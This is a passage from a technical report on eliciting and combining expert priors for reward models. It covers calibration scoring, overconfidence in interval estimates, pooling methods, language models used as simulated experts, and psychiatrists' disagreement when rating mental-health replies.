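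The score is a p-value, so a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as B only about 1.4% of the time. It isn't the probability that B is calibrated. Most of B's low score comes from the outer bins, which hold five of the ten true values instead of the expected one. Colson and Cooke make the same point with a simpler test that counts only the misses, meaning true values in the outer bins. A calibrated expert has a 7% chance of three or more misses in ten, a 1% chance of four or more and a 0.2% chance of five or more.

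### What ten questions can resolve

A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because 5% of ten is half a question and whole counts cannot match the expected shares. Hanea and Nane point out that a score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. They also warn that with ten questions the statistic is far from a true chi-square distribution. Since no outcome fits better than A's, a calibrated expert is certain to do no better than A, and the exact p-value is 1. For B, the probabilities of all outcomes that fit as badly or worse add up to 0.0095, whereas the chi-square approximation gives 0.014. The approximation therefore distorts high scores more than it distorts B's.

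Differences between good scores mean very little. If one of A's true values moved from the third bin to the lowest, the score would drop from 0.83 to 0.31. Hanea and Nane take an expert with A's counts and change four of the medians to equal the true values exactly. The expert's best guesses are now better, but the score falls to 0.39 because the method assigns a true value that equals the median to the lower bin. They advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and ignoring finer distinctions.

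With only ten independent questions, even that threshold usually misses moderate overconfidence and sometimes misses severe overconfidence. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, with misses equally likely on either side, will still score above 0.05 about one time in four. If the intervals contain the truth 70% of the time, the expert will pass about seven times in ten. The threshold rarely rejects a calibrated expert, who has about a 3% chance of scoring below 0.05.

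Scores also depend on the number of questions. If B had answered 20 questions instead of ten, with the same bin shares, the statistic would double and the score would fall from 0.014 to about 0.0001. Analysts can compare scores across studies only after adjusting for this. Dependence between questions reduces their effective number. If B's ten questions were equivalent to only six independent ones, the statistic would fall to 6.4 and the score would rise to about 0.09. In Calleo's simulations with dependent questions, the standard score was below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%.

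### The information score

Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward vague answers. If a physician gave ranges so wide that they contained all ten true values, with five above the median estimates and five below, the calibration score would still be 0.55. An expert who says that between 5% and 95% of users prefer detail may be perfectly calibrated and still tell the developers almost nothing.

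The Classical Model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. For each bin, the analyst takes the probability f that the expert assigned to it (5% or 45%) and the fraction r of the possible range that it covers, then sums f × ln(f/r) over the bins. If the quantity is a percentage, with a possible range of 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. The analyst then averages the expert's scores over all the seed questions.

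The score depends on how the expert spreads probability within the interval as well as on the interval's width. Hanea and Nane's example of 15, 17 and 75 has a 90% interval three times as wide as that of the 40–50–60 expert, but it also scores 1.15 because it puts 45% of the probability within two percentage points. Fitting a bell curve to the outer percentiles would lose this concentration, so developers should look at all three numbers before choosing the form of the prior.

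*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which assesses a World Health Organization project on foodborne disease, gives reasons for measuring information this way. The measure doesn't depend on the units, and it changes slowly, so a twofold difference between experts is already very noticeable. Colson and Cooke note that information scores within a study typically vary by a factor of about three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Calibration therefore dominates when analysts multiply the two to get performance weights, and an expert can't make up for many misses by giving narrow ranges.

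### How overconfident experts are

When people give intervals that they are 90% sure contain the true value, usually only about half of the intervals do. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) cite earlier studies in which 30% to 60% of intervals contained the true value, and test whether expertise helps. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design keeps differences in age or education between the groups from being mistaken for effects of expertise.

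Half the questions in each field asked for a percentage, the same kind of answer as a share of user choices. On these, the experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts knew more, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects nearly canceled out. On questions that asked for quantities, such as IBM's revenue, experts did somewhat better, with intervals that contained the truth 43% of the time, against 36% for novices. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this was an exception, caused by novices' trouble with very large numbers.

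Experts are worth consulting for a reward model because their midpoints were closer to the truth, but the narrowness of their intervals is a reason to distrust the prior weight they imply. Developers are unlikely to notice this problem unaided. In a second experiment, 136 students predicted the first group's hit rates on the percentage questions. They expected 48% for novices, which was close to the truth, and 75% for experts.

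The participants didn't make these kinds of judgments regularly at work, and practice might help. McKenzie and colleagues mention auditors whose 98% intervals for account balances contained the truth 93% of the time. Those auditors had also received detailed training in probability and a chance to revise their answers, so it's unclear how much of their success came from experience. But foreign exchange experts' 90% intervals for rates a day or a week ahead contained the truth only 40% to 56% of the time, no better than those of informed novices.

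In studies using the Classical Model, experts answered questions in their own fields for real clients. Colson and Cooke analyzed 33 such studies from 2006 to March 2015, most of which used ten seed questions. Of the 320 scored experts, 233 (73%) had calibration scores below 0.05, the same proportion that Hanea and Nane report. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Extensive experience did not ensure good calibration. All nine Great Lakes experts had it, yet their scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

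If every expert had a hit rate of 50%, with misses equally likely on both sides, about 75% would score below 0.05 on ten independent questions, close to the observed 73%. But only about 20% would score below 0.0001, so some of the 320 experts probably had hit rates well below 50%, or their seed questions shared a cause. Given Calleo's result, the 73% could overstate individual miscalibration. But dependence between questions doesn't lower the average hit rate of calibrated experts, so it can't explain why intervals miss half the time across so many sets of questions.

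One main objection to the claim that experts are overconfident is that the word covers several different errors. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), an interdisciplinary review, found mixed results on whether people with expert knowledge overrate the correctness of their judgments, and found that experts tend to underrate themselves compared with their peers. But the error that matters for a prior is the width of the interval, and there the review agrees with the other evidence that experts give ranges that are too narrow, whether one defines expertise by experience, knowledge or job title. It adds that this is probably true of people in general.

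The other objection is that people who give narrow intervals may be trying to be helpful. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second is correct, but many people would still prefer the first. In everyday conversation, a good answer balances accuracy against usefulness, and experts may carry this habit into a survey that asks for 90% intervals. On this view, they know more about their own uncertainty than their intervals suggest. There is some support for this in how people estimate what share of their own 90% intervals contain the truth. They typically give a figure below 90% but above their actual hit rate.

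The wording of the question also affects calibration. In one comparison of people asked for 80% intervals, those who gave the whole interval at once captured the true value 39% of the time, while those who gave the lower and upper limits separately did so 57% of the time. This favors asking for each percentile in a separate question, but 57% is still well below 80%, and the experts in the Classical Model studies did poorly even though they stated percentiles. A developer who copies an overly narrow interval into the reward model gives the prior too much weight, whether the expert misjudged the uncertainty or only reported it too narrowly.

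Replacing the physician with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate health, personality and job-market statistics and give 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models were more accurate, but longer reasoning didn't consistently help. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that models' 99% intervals contained the true value 65% of the time on average. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies, so developers should measure how often the intervals from the model they use contain the true value.

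### Correcting the prior weight

An expert's hit rate can be used to correct the weight of their prior. Suppose the expert's errors follow a bell curve around the truth, and their 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time. A 90% interval should extend 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median, but an interval with a 50% hit rate extends only 0.674. The true standard deviation is therefore 1.645/0.674, or 2.44, times the stated one. Since n0 = σ²/τ², the prior weight must shrink by the square of that factor, 5.95. A prior with a stated weight of 100 comparisons should count for about 17.

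The next table gives the correction for other hit rates. Its last column gives the number of comparisons beyond which an estimate that uses the uncorrected prior is worse than one from the data alone. This number comes from the break-even condition, averaged over many questions.

| Actual hit rate of 90% intervals | True spread relative to stated spread | Corrected n0, if stated as 100 | Uncorrected prior does harm after |
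|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 100 | never |
| 75% | 1.43 | 49 | about 2,200 comparisons |
| 60% | 1.95 | 26 | 55 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 17 | 25 |
| 44% | 2.82 | 13 | 17 |
| 30% | 4.27 | 5 | 6 |

An uncorrected prior would be nearly harmless at a hit rate of 75%, which the students expected of experts. At 50%, it does harm on average once the number of comparisons exceeds about a quarter of its stated weight. McKenzie and colleagues measured a hit rate of 44% on percentage questions, which requires a slightly larger correction than a 50% rate does, reducing n0 from 100 to 13.

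To apply the correction to a Beta prior, developers multiply both parameters by the same factor. With a hit rate of 50%, Beta(80, 20) becomes roughly Beta(13.4, 3.4). The physician's best guess is still 80%, but the 90% interval widens from 73–86% to about 62–93%. In the earlier case where only 40% of users prefer the detailed answer, reversing the prior would take about 50 comparisons instead of 300.

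The corrected prior can still be worth the physician's time. Geng and colleagues report half an hour per comparison, so a physician could label 16 pairs in an eight-hour day. If the physician instead spends the day on ten seed questions and ten questions of interest, the developers get ten priors, each worth about 17 comparisons on its own question. For a single question of interest, labeling would be a better use of the day.

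The hit rate is hard to measure with so few seed questions. If five of an expert's ten intervals contain the truth, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run hit rate runs from about 19% to 81%, and a stated prior weight of 100 could correspond to anywhere from 2 to 64. Developers can get a more precise estimate from the same ten questions by measuring how far each true value lies from the median, in units of the stated standard deviation, and averaging the squares. This average estimates the factor by which to divide the stated weight n0. If it is 5.95, the plausible range for the corrected weight narrows to between about 5 and 34. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors, so one very large miss can dominate it. A sensible compromise is to start with a correction based on the typical hit rate of about 50% and adjust it only partway toward the estimate from the expert's own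 seed questions.

Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which doesn't assume a bell curve. They set aside 30% of the questions and, for each one, divided the error of the model's estimate by the width of its interval. They then stretched the intervals on the remaining questions by a factor that would have covered about 95% of the errors on the first set. Actual coverage rose close to 95% for most combinations of model, settings and dataset. Epstein and colleagues got similar results for 99% intervals. The method works for human experts too, but it needs more seed questions than they usually answer. With ten questions, a 90% interval has to stretch far enough to cover the largest scaled error. A 95% interval requires at least 19 questions. The coverage guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the ones used for the correction.

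None of these corrections changes the expert's best guess, so developers should also check whether the expert's answers to seed questions are mostly too high or mostly too low. On one set of American health statistics in the study by Hobor and colleagues, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Wider intervals around 18% would contain the truth more often, but a prior built on them would still pull every estimate toward a number far too low. If an expert's errors are mostly in one direction, developers should shift the best guess first, then calculate the prior weight from the remaining errors.

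## Combining several experts into one prior

Correcting the width of one physician's interval still leaves the developers dependent on that physician's best guess. A panel reduces that dependence, but the developers must decide how much the experts may influence one another and how to combine their distributions into one prior. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe general agreement that structured groups reduce bias, but continuing disagreement about how best to elicit and combine their judgments. The evidence discussed here comes from engineering, ecology, food safety, cybersecurity and ordinary regression, and none of the studies tested these methods on a reward model.

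### Four protocols

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and main arguments. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior doctor to contradict a professor. But a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The final agreement can also mislead, because panelists tend to move toward the panel's average, which narrows the spread of answers even if nobody has learned anything about the question.

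SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings the experts together with a facilitator. They review a dossier of evidence, practice stating probabilities, and privately write down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator plots everyone's curves side by side, and the experts explain why they differ. The group then agrees on one distribution by asking what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Developers can use that distribution as a prior without a pooling formula, and they get a record of the reasons behind it. However, a confident senior member can dominate the discussion, the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and the basic protocol doesn't test the consensus on questions with known answers.

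*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps of IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts investigate the question and give a private first estimate. They then see one another's answers, discuss them, and give a private second estimate. The analyst usually averages these second estimates with equal weights. An expert can therefore learn from the discussion without having to agree with the group. The process can run by email, and most of the benefit comes from the first five to twelve experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses IDEA to estimate the parameters of its risk models. The main drawback is that a poorly informed expert counts as much as the best one.

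Cooke's Classical Model relies on individual answers and a formula. Each expert gives percentiles for the seed questions and the questions of interest, usually in an interview. The analyst then computes a weighted average of their distributions, known as a linear pool:

p(θ) = w1 × p1(θ) + w2 × p2(θ) + …

Each expert's performance weight w is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Suppose physicians A and B, whose calibration scores were 0.83 and 0.014, have information scores of 0.55 and 1.15. The products are 0.46 and 0.016, so A gets 97% of the weight even though B's answers are more informative. The analyst usually also gives no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score, chosen to maximize the pool's score on the seed questions. One or two experts often end up with all the weight. The analyst also scores an equal-weight pool, and the participants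 normally agree in advance to use whichever pool scores higher.

This approach has the advantage of testing the final pool against reality, but it requires good seed questions and an analyst who can explain the scoring. It also gives experts no chance to correct one another's misunderstandings. The protocols can be combined, as when Hemming and colleagues applied performance weights to answers that experts had given under IDEA.

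### Averaging percentiles and averaging distributions

Suppose one expert's 90% interval for a quantity is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. The easiest way to combine them is to average the lower limits and the upper limits, which gives 5 to 6. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses this example to show that the result can be as narrow as the original intervals but overlap neither, putting high confidence in values that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions instead gives a 90% interval from just above 0 to just below 11. If both experts' distributions are bell curves, almost all the probability stays near the two original ranges.

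The same thing can happen with a reward parameter. Suppose one physician expects 80% of users to prefer the detailed answer and states Beta(80, 20), while another expects 20% and states Beta(20, 80). Averaging their percentiles gives a median of 50% and a 90% interval from 43.5% to 56.5%, which is roughly Beta(80, 80). The combined prior has a weight of 160 comparisons, more than the 100 each physician claimed, even though the two sharply disagree.

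The table compares this with three alternatives. Multiplying the distributions treats the two physicians as independent sources of evidence. The last row replaces the linear pool with a single curve with the same mean and variance.

| How the developers combine the two experts | Resulting prior | Estimate after 8 of 10 users choose detail | Estimate after 55 of 100 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the percentiles | about Beta(80, 80) | 52% | 52% |
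| Multiply the distributions | Beta(99, 99) | 51% | 52% |
| Average the distributions | half Beta(80, 20), half Beta(20, 80) | 80% | 67% |
| Average them, then fit one curve | about Beta(0.9, 0.9) | 76% | 55% |

When 8 of 10 users choose the detailed answer, the first two priors barely change. If users kept choosing it 80% of the time, the prior from averaged percentiles would need 320 comparisons to raise its estimate to 70%. The linear pool responds almost at once because Bayes' rule shifts weight toward whichever expert predicted the choices better. Those ten choices raise the odds on the first physician from even to about 1,700 to 1.

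The last column shows a weakness of the linear pool. If users are almost evenly split, both physicians are wrong, and the pool left very little probability in the middle. A small majority for the detailed answer is enough to shift the pool toward the first physician's prior, and its estimate of 67% is well above the observed 55%. Averaging distributions protects the developers when one of the experts is right, but much less when the truth lies between them. The single fitted curve does reasonably well in both cases because it carries only as much weight as about two comparisons, but for the same reason it saves almost no labeling. It is also easier to build into a neural reward model, because a prior with two peaks becomes a penalty with two low points, and training may settle at whichever is nearer to its starting point.

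The result of averaging percentiles also depends on the scale. If the developers convert the two physicians' answers to Bradley–Terry score differences before averaging, the result has a prior weight of about 63 instead of 160. The linear pool is the same on either scale.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why averaging experts' percentiles produces such narrow distributions. Averaging percentiles is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities at matching percentiles, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is about 0.02. In 18 of the 33 studies they analyzed, the averaged percentiles had a calibration score below 0.05, and in nine of those it was below 0.001.

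Hemming and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They divided 58 participants into eight groups and asked 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at the next survey. In the median group, 90% intervals contained the true answer 77% of the time when percentiles were averaged and 85% of the time when distributions were averaged. Part of the overconfidence came from how the scoring handled two questions whose answers were zero. After an adjustment for this, the figures were 76% for averaged percentiles and 90% for equal-weight averages of distributions.

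### The evidence for performance weights

Cooke and colleagues tested performance weights on 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. Analysts rarely learn the true answers to the questions of interest, so the test could use only the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the resulting pool on the rest. For a study with ten seed questions, they repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing eight and averaged the results. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about 2 in 10 million.

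The score was the product of calibration and information, and the improvement came from information. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. This loss is small, since an expert with perfect calibration would average 0.5. In Colson and Cooke's analysis of the first 33 of these studies, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to intervals about half as wide. Because the prior weight n0 depends on the square of the width, a developer who switched from equal to performance weights would typically get a prior that counts for about four times as many comparisons.

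It is harder to tell whether the prior deserves that extra weight, because two test questions are too few to measure calibration well. A pool whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time will still capture both answers a quarter of the time, and the 45 splits are not independent because they all reuse the same ten questions. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight under at least one choice of 13 training questions. Seven of those eight received all the weight under some choices and none under others.

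Equal-weight pools were surprisingly well calibrated. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had individual calibration scores below 0.05, but their equal-weight pools scored about as well as a calibrated expert would. Disagreement among the experts widens a pool, and in these studies it roughly made up for their narrow intervals. Developers who widen every expert's interval before averaging the distributions may therefore get a prior that is too wide. It is better to pool first, score the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and correct its prior weight from its own hit rate. Disagreement compensates for narrow intervals less reliably when there are only two or three experts.

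Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the pools' medians were from the truth, using the plain average of the experts' medians as a benchmark. For each of 570 predictions, they divided the benchmark's error by the error of a pool's median, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. It was 1.65 for performance weights and 1.46 for equal weights. A ratio of 1.65 means that the pool's error was typically 1/1.65, or 61%, of the benchmark's, so errors were about 39% smaller with performance weights and, by the same calculation, 32% smaller with equal weights. The paper presents the ratios as improvements of 65% and 46%, but these percentages are not the reductions in error.

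Most of that gain requires no seed questions. Averaging whole distributions instead of medians accounts for the 32%, and performance weights reduce the remaining error by only about another 12%. Even the 12% may be too high, because the same seed questions set the weights and supplied the true answers used to measure the error. The larger gain arises because a few very high guesses can pull up an average of medians without moving the median of a pool much. In a food safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

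Differences in experts' scores could also come from luck with the seed questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, creating 1,000 scrambled panels per study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones. But the real panel's average calibration score was above the median of its scrambled versions in 42 of the 49 studies, and the real panels' scores also varied more. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about one study in five. In the rest, skill carried over from one seed question to another, although this doesn't prove that it carries over to the questions of interest.

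### The case for equal weights

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment: Do Good Things Come to Those Who Weight?*, argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is so hard to measure reliably. Cooke objected in a reply, also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence can settle the matter. The 49-study analysis uses newer and better-documented studies than the tests available in 2015 did, but it is still a reanalysis of consulting projects, and Cooke, who invented the method, is one of its authors.

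Part of the earlier dispute was about how to test the weights. Colson and Cooke describe analyses that removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the pool on the missing question. One such analysis favored performance weights in nine of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Later analyses by another team found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that the procedure is biased. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and half the tosses so far are heads. Both experts fit the data equally well and get equal weight, so the pool gives tails a probability of 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert fit four times as well as the second, so the pool gives tails a probability of only 32% when it is tested on that tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the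 pool always does worse on the missing toss.

Holding out 20% of the questions reduces this problem, and performance weights still outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analyzed. In a study from San Diego, however, equal weights did better at every size of training set, although performance weights had looked better on the full set of seed questions. Hemming and colleagues likewise conclude that performance weights don't guarantee improvement. In their reef study, performance weights gave narrower intervals than equal weights with about the same calibration, but some groups' best estimates became worse than those of the median individual. Hemming and colleagues scored the pools on the same questions they had used to set the weights, so even these results may overstate how well the method works.

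Equal weights also avoid the work of finding questions to test the experts on. Hemming and colleagues had trouble finding questions about the reef whose answers would arrive within three to six months, although agencies monitor it closely. Equal weights are still better than relying on the most eminent expert. In the reef study, some individuals beat their group's average, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings didn't predict which ones would.

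Developers of reward models could run something close to the experiment that Bolger and Rowe want. They can learn what share of users prefer a detailed answer as soon as enough users have chosen, whereas a volcanologist may wait decades for an answer. A developer could build one prior with equal weights and another with performance weights, then test both against the first few thousand comparisons. Until someone does this, averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights is the sensible default. Performance weights become more attractive when the panel has plenty of varied seed questions and at least one member with a good calibration score. In the 49 studies, they raised the combined score by a factor of 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score exceeded 0.5, and by a factor of only 1.2 otherwise.

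### Errors that every expert shares

Pooling reduces error because one expert's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Errors that all the experts share don't cancel. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of K equally good experts provides as much information as this many independent ones:

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size provides no more than two would. Physicians who studied the same guidelines, work in the same hospital and read the same briefing could easily have correlated errors.

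The harm from a bias that experts share depends on the pooling rule. Suppose five physicians all expect 80% of users to prefer the detailed answer and state Beta(80, 20), when the true share is 40%. Averaging their distributions gives Beta(80, 20) again, which takes 300 comparisons to reverse, the same as for one physician. Multiplying the distributions as if the physicians were independent gives Beta(396, 96), which takes 1,500. More generally, Zou and Liu (2026) state in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* that if sources share a fixed bias, multiplying more of their distributions narrows the prior around the wrong value until the probability that its intervals contain the truth falls to zero.

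Performance weights can't remove a shared error either, because they only redistribute influence within the panel. The weights add up to one whether the best calibration score is 0.8 or 0.0001, so developers who look only at the weights won't notice if everyone did badly. In seven of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analyzed, even the best expert scored below 0.05. Discussion may help if one member knows something the others have missed, but if all the physicians overlook whether a patient can afford a drug, a better protocol or formula won't add that consideration to the prior.

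### Language models as experts

Language models can answer elicitation questions in minutes, which removes most of the cost of a panel. *Scalable Delphi* runs the whole Delphi procedure with language models. One model plays several experts with different professional backgrounds, and a model acting as mediator summarizes their answers between rounds. To check the estimates, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. They withheld one AI agent's success rate and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions.

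With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, the panels' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when predicting the average of the other agents. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations within each task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The models' stated ranges were much less reliable than their estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals.

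Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts with simulated experts. In one, on how much AI would help people write malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5.0 points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. In another, on ransomware, the models' estimates of ransom payments were too low. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had misread an ambiguous question, so Lorenz and Fritz reworded it and ran the panel again, which with human experts would have meant reconvening the panel.

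A panel of simulated experts is less diverse than its variety of characters suggests. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points when the same model played different characters, and by 4.8 points when different models played the same character. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. The final spread among characters is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

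*AutoElicit* (2024) prompts a language model to play a domain expert and give prior distributions for a predictive model, then combines the answers to many rewordings of the request. The paper reports better accuracy when labeled examples are scarce, including on a private dataset of urinary tract infections. Zou and Liu tested the same basic idea more skeptically, with Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They prompted each model for a best guess and a standard deviation for every coefficient in a regression, such as the effect of floor area on the price of a house. They compared the resulting priors with the best of several standard priors centered on zero, which use no knowledge of the subject.

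In tests with the smaller model on 18 outside problems, each with 20 data points, the language model's prior reduced prediction error on six problems by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased error on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated. In a separate test on New York house sales from 2026, which the model could not have seen in training, the prior reduced error by 5.8% with 20 sales but gave no benefit with 100. The stated standard deviations did not indicate how accurate the prior was, since the 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem.

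Asking a model for more answers doesn't help, since the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and models from different companies. At a correlation of 0.93, the formula for correlated experts makes 20 answers worth about 1.07 independent ones. Most of this evidence comes from the smaller model, and Zou and Liu did not measure the correlation between several leading models.

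Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, when the regression needed its effect with the other features held fixed. A reward model built from named features would have the same problem. A language model asked how much raters value length may describe how often they choose longer answers. But longer answers are often more accurate too, so a prior that adds this figure to a separate weight for accuracy counts part of the benefit of accuracy twice. Developers can reduce the risk by asking about pairs of answers that differ only in length, though changing the wording of the request did not fix the problem in Zou and Liu's regressions.

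Web access isn't a reliable remedy either. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search increased the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models tested, seemed to improve.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts were both interested in simulated experts and doubtful about them. Human specialists are scarce and expensive, and some early results are promising. But there is little empirical validation, the answers reflect whatever was common in the training data, and *AutoElicit* worked on structured prediction tasks that are less ambiguous than questions about AI risk. Jackson and colleagues are also concerned about circularity, because the tool that produces the estimates has the same kind of architecture as the systems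 being assessed.

This circularity is worse for reward models because, as Christian and colleagues found, they inherit values from the language models they start from. If a related language model also serves as an expert, the same bias can enter through both the starting model and the stated prior, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If a language model also labels the comparisons, the preference data may repeat the bias a third time. Having physicians answer a sample of the same questions gives the developers at least one source whose errors don't come from a language model.

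## Disagreement among experts, and between experts and later raters

Seed questions can test an expert's forecast of what users will choose, but not a value judgment, such as the view that an assistant should always remind a distressed user that it isn't a professional. Experts can disagree about either, and developers need to handle the two kinds of disagreement differently.

### Predictions and standards

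Many expert statements combine a prediction with a standard. For example, a psychiatrist might say that a good reply to someone with suicidal thoughts states that it comes from an AI. The psychiatrist may be predicting that some users would otherwise mistake the reply for professional advice, and that few will stop reading because of the notice. Developers can test this prediction by measuring both proportions in an experiment. The standard is how many readers the psychiatrist would accept losing to prevent one misunderstanding.

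Two psychiatrists might agree that, for every 100 users, the notice prevents five misunderstandings and drives three users away. Their calibration scores would then be identical, but they could still disagree about whether to keep the notice. One who considers the two harms equally bad will want to keep it. Another who considers losing a user twice as bad as a misunderstanding will want to drop it, because the three lost users count as much as six misunderstandings and the notice prevents only five.

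To separate the two parts, developers can ask each expert, "If an experiment showed that nobody mistakes these replies for professional advice, would you still require the notice?" If the expert says no, the requirement rests on a prediction, which developers can encode as a prior and correct with data. An expert who would still require the notice is applying a standard, which may be a good one, but developers should record it as a decision and note who made it, instead of treating it as a number of comparisons.

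### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how closely trained experts agree on such judgments. They wrote 90 messages from fictional users with mental health problems and collected a reply to each from four language models, 360 replies in all. Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm, which gave 1,080 annotations of eight ratings each. The psychiatrists had practiced with the scales in a 90-minute session and did not know which model had written each reply.

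The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or noise. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 indicates poor agreement. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087, for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, to 0.295, for active listening.

Disagreement was especially wide on suicide and self-harm. The mean absolute deviation, which measures how far apart the three ratings were, was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm. Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly higher deviation, 0.602, although Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement. The lowest deviation was 0.461, for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity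 disorder.

On the boundaries factor, a second measure of agreement, Krippendorff's α, was −0.203, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters differed in strictness on this factor. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of the replies and averaged 2.13, while Rater A averaged 3.82. This difference explains both the negative α and the slightly positive ICC better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low. The positive ICC suggests that the raters did not rank the replies in opposite orders.

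Preference data would not show this kind of disagreement. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a rater's general strictness cancels out. Rater C would usually see a tie when comparing two replies on boundaries, and the reward model would learn their order from the other raters. The data would not record Rater C's objection that almost none of the replies were good enough.

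In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical approach. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Rater C emphasized cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or adjudication would help, because a rater would have to give up a defensible position.

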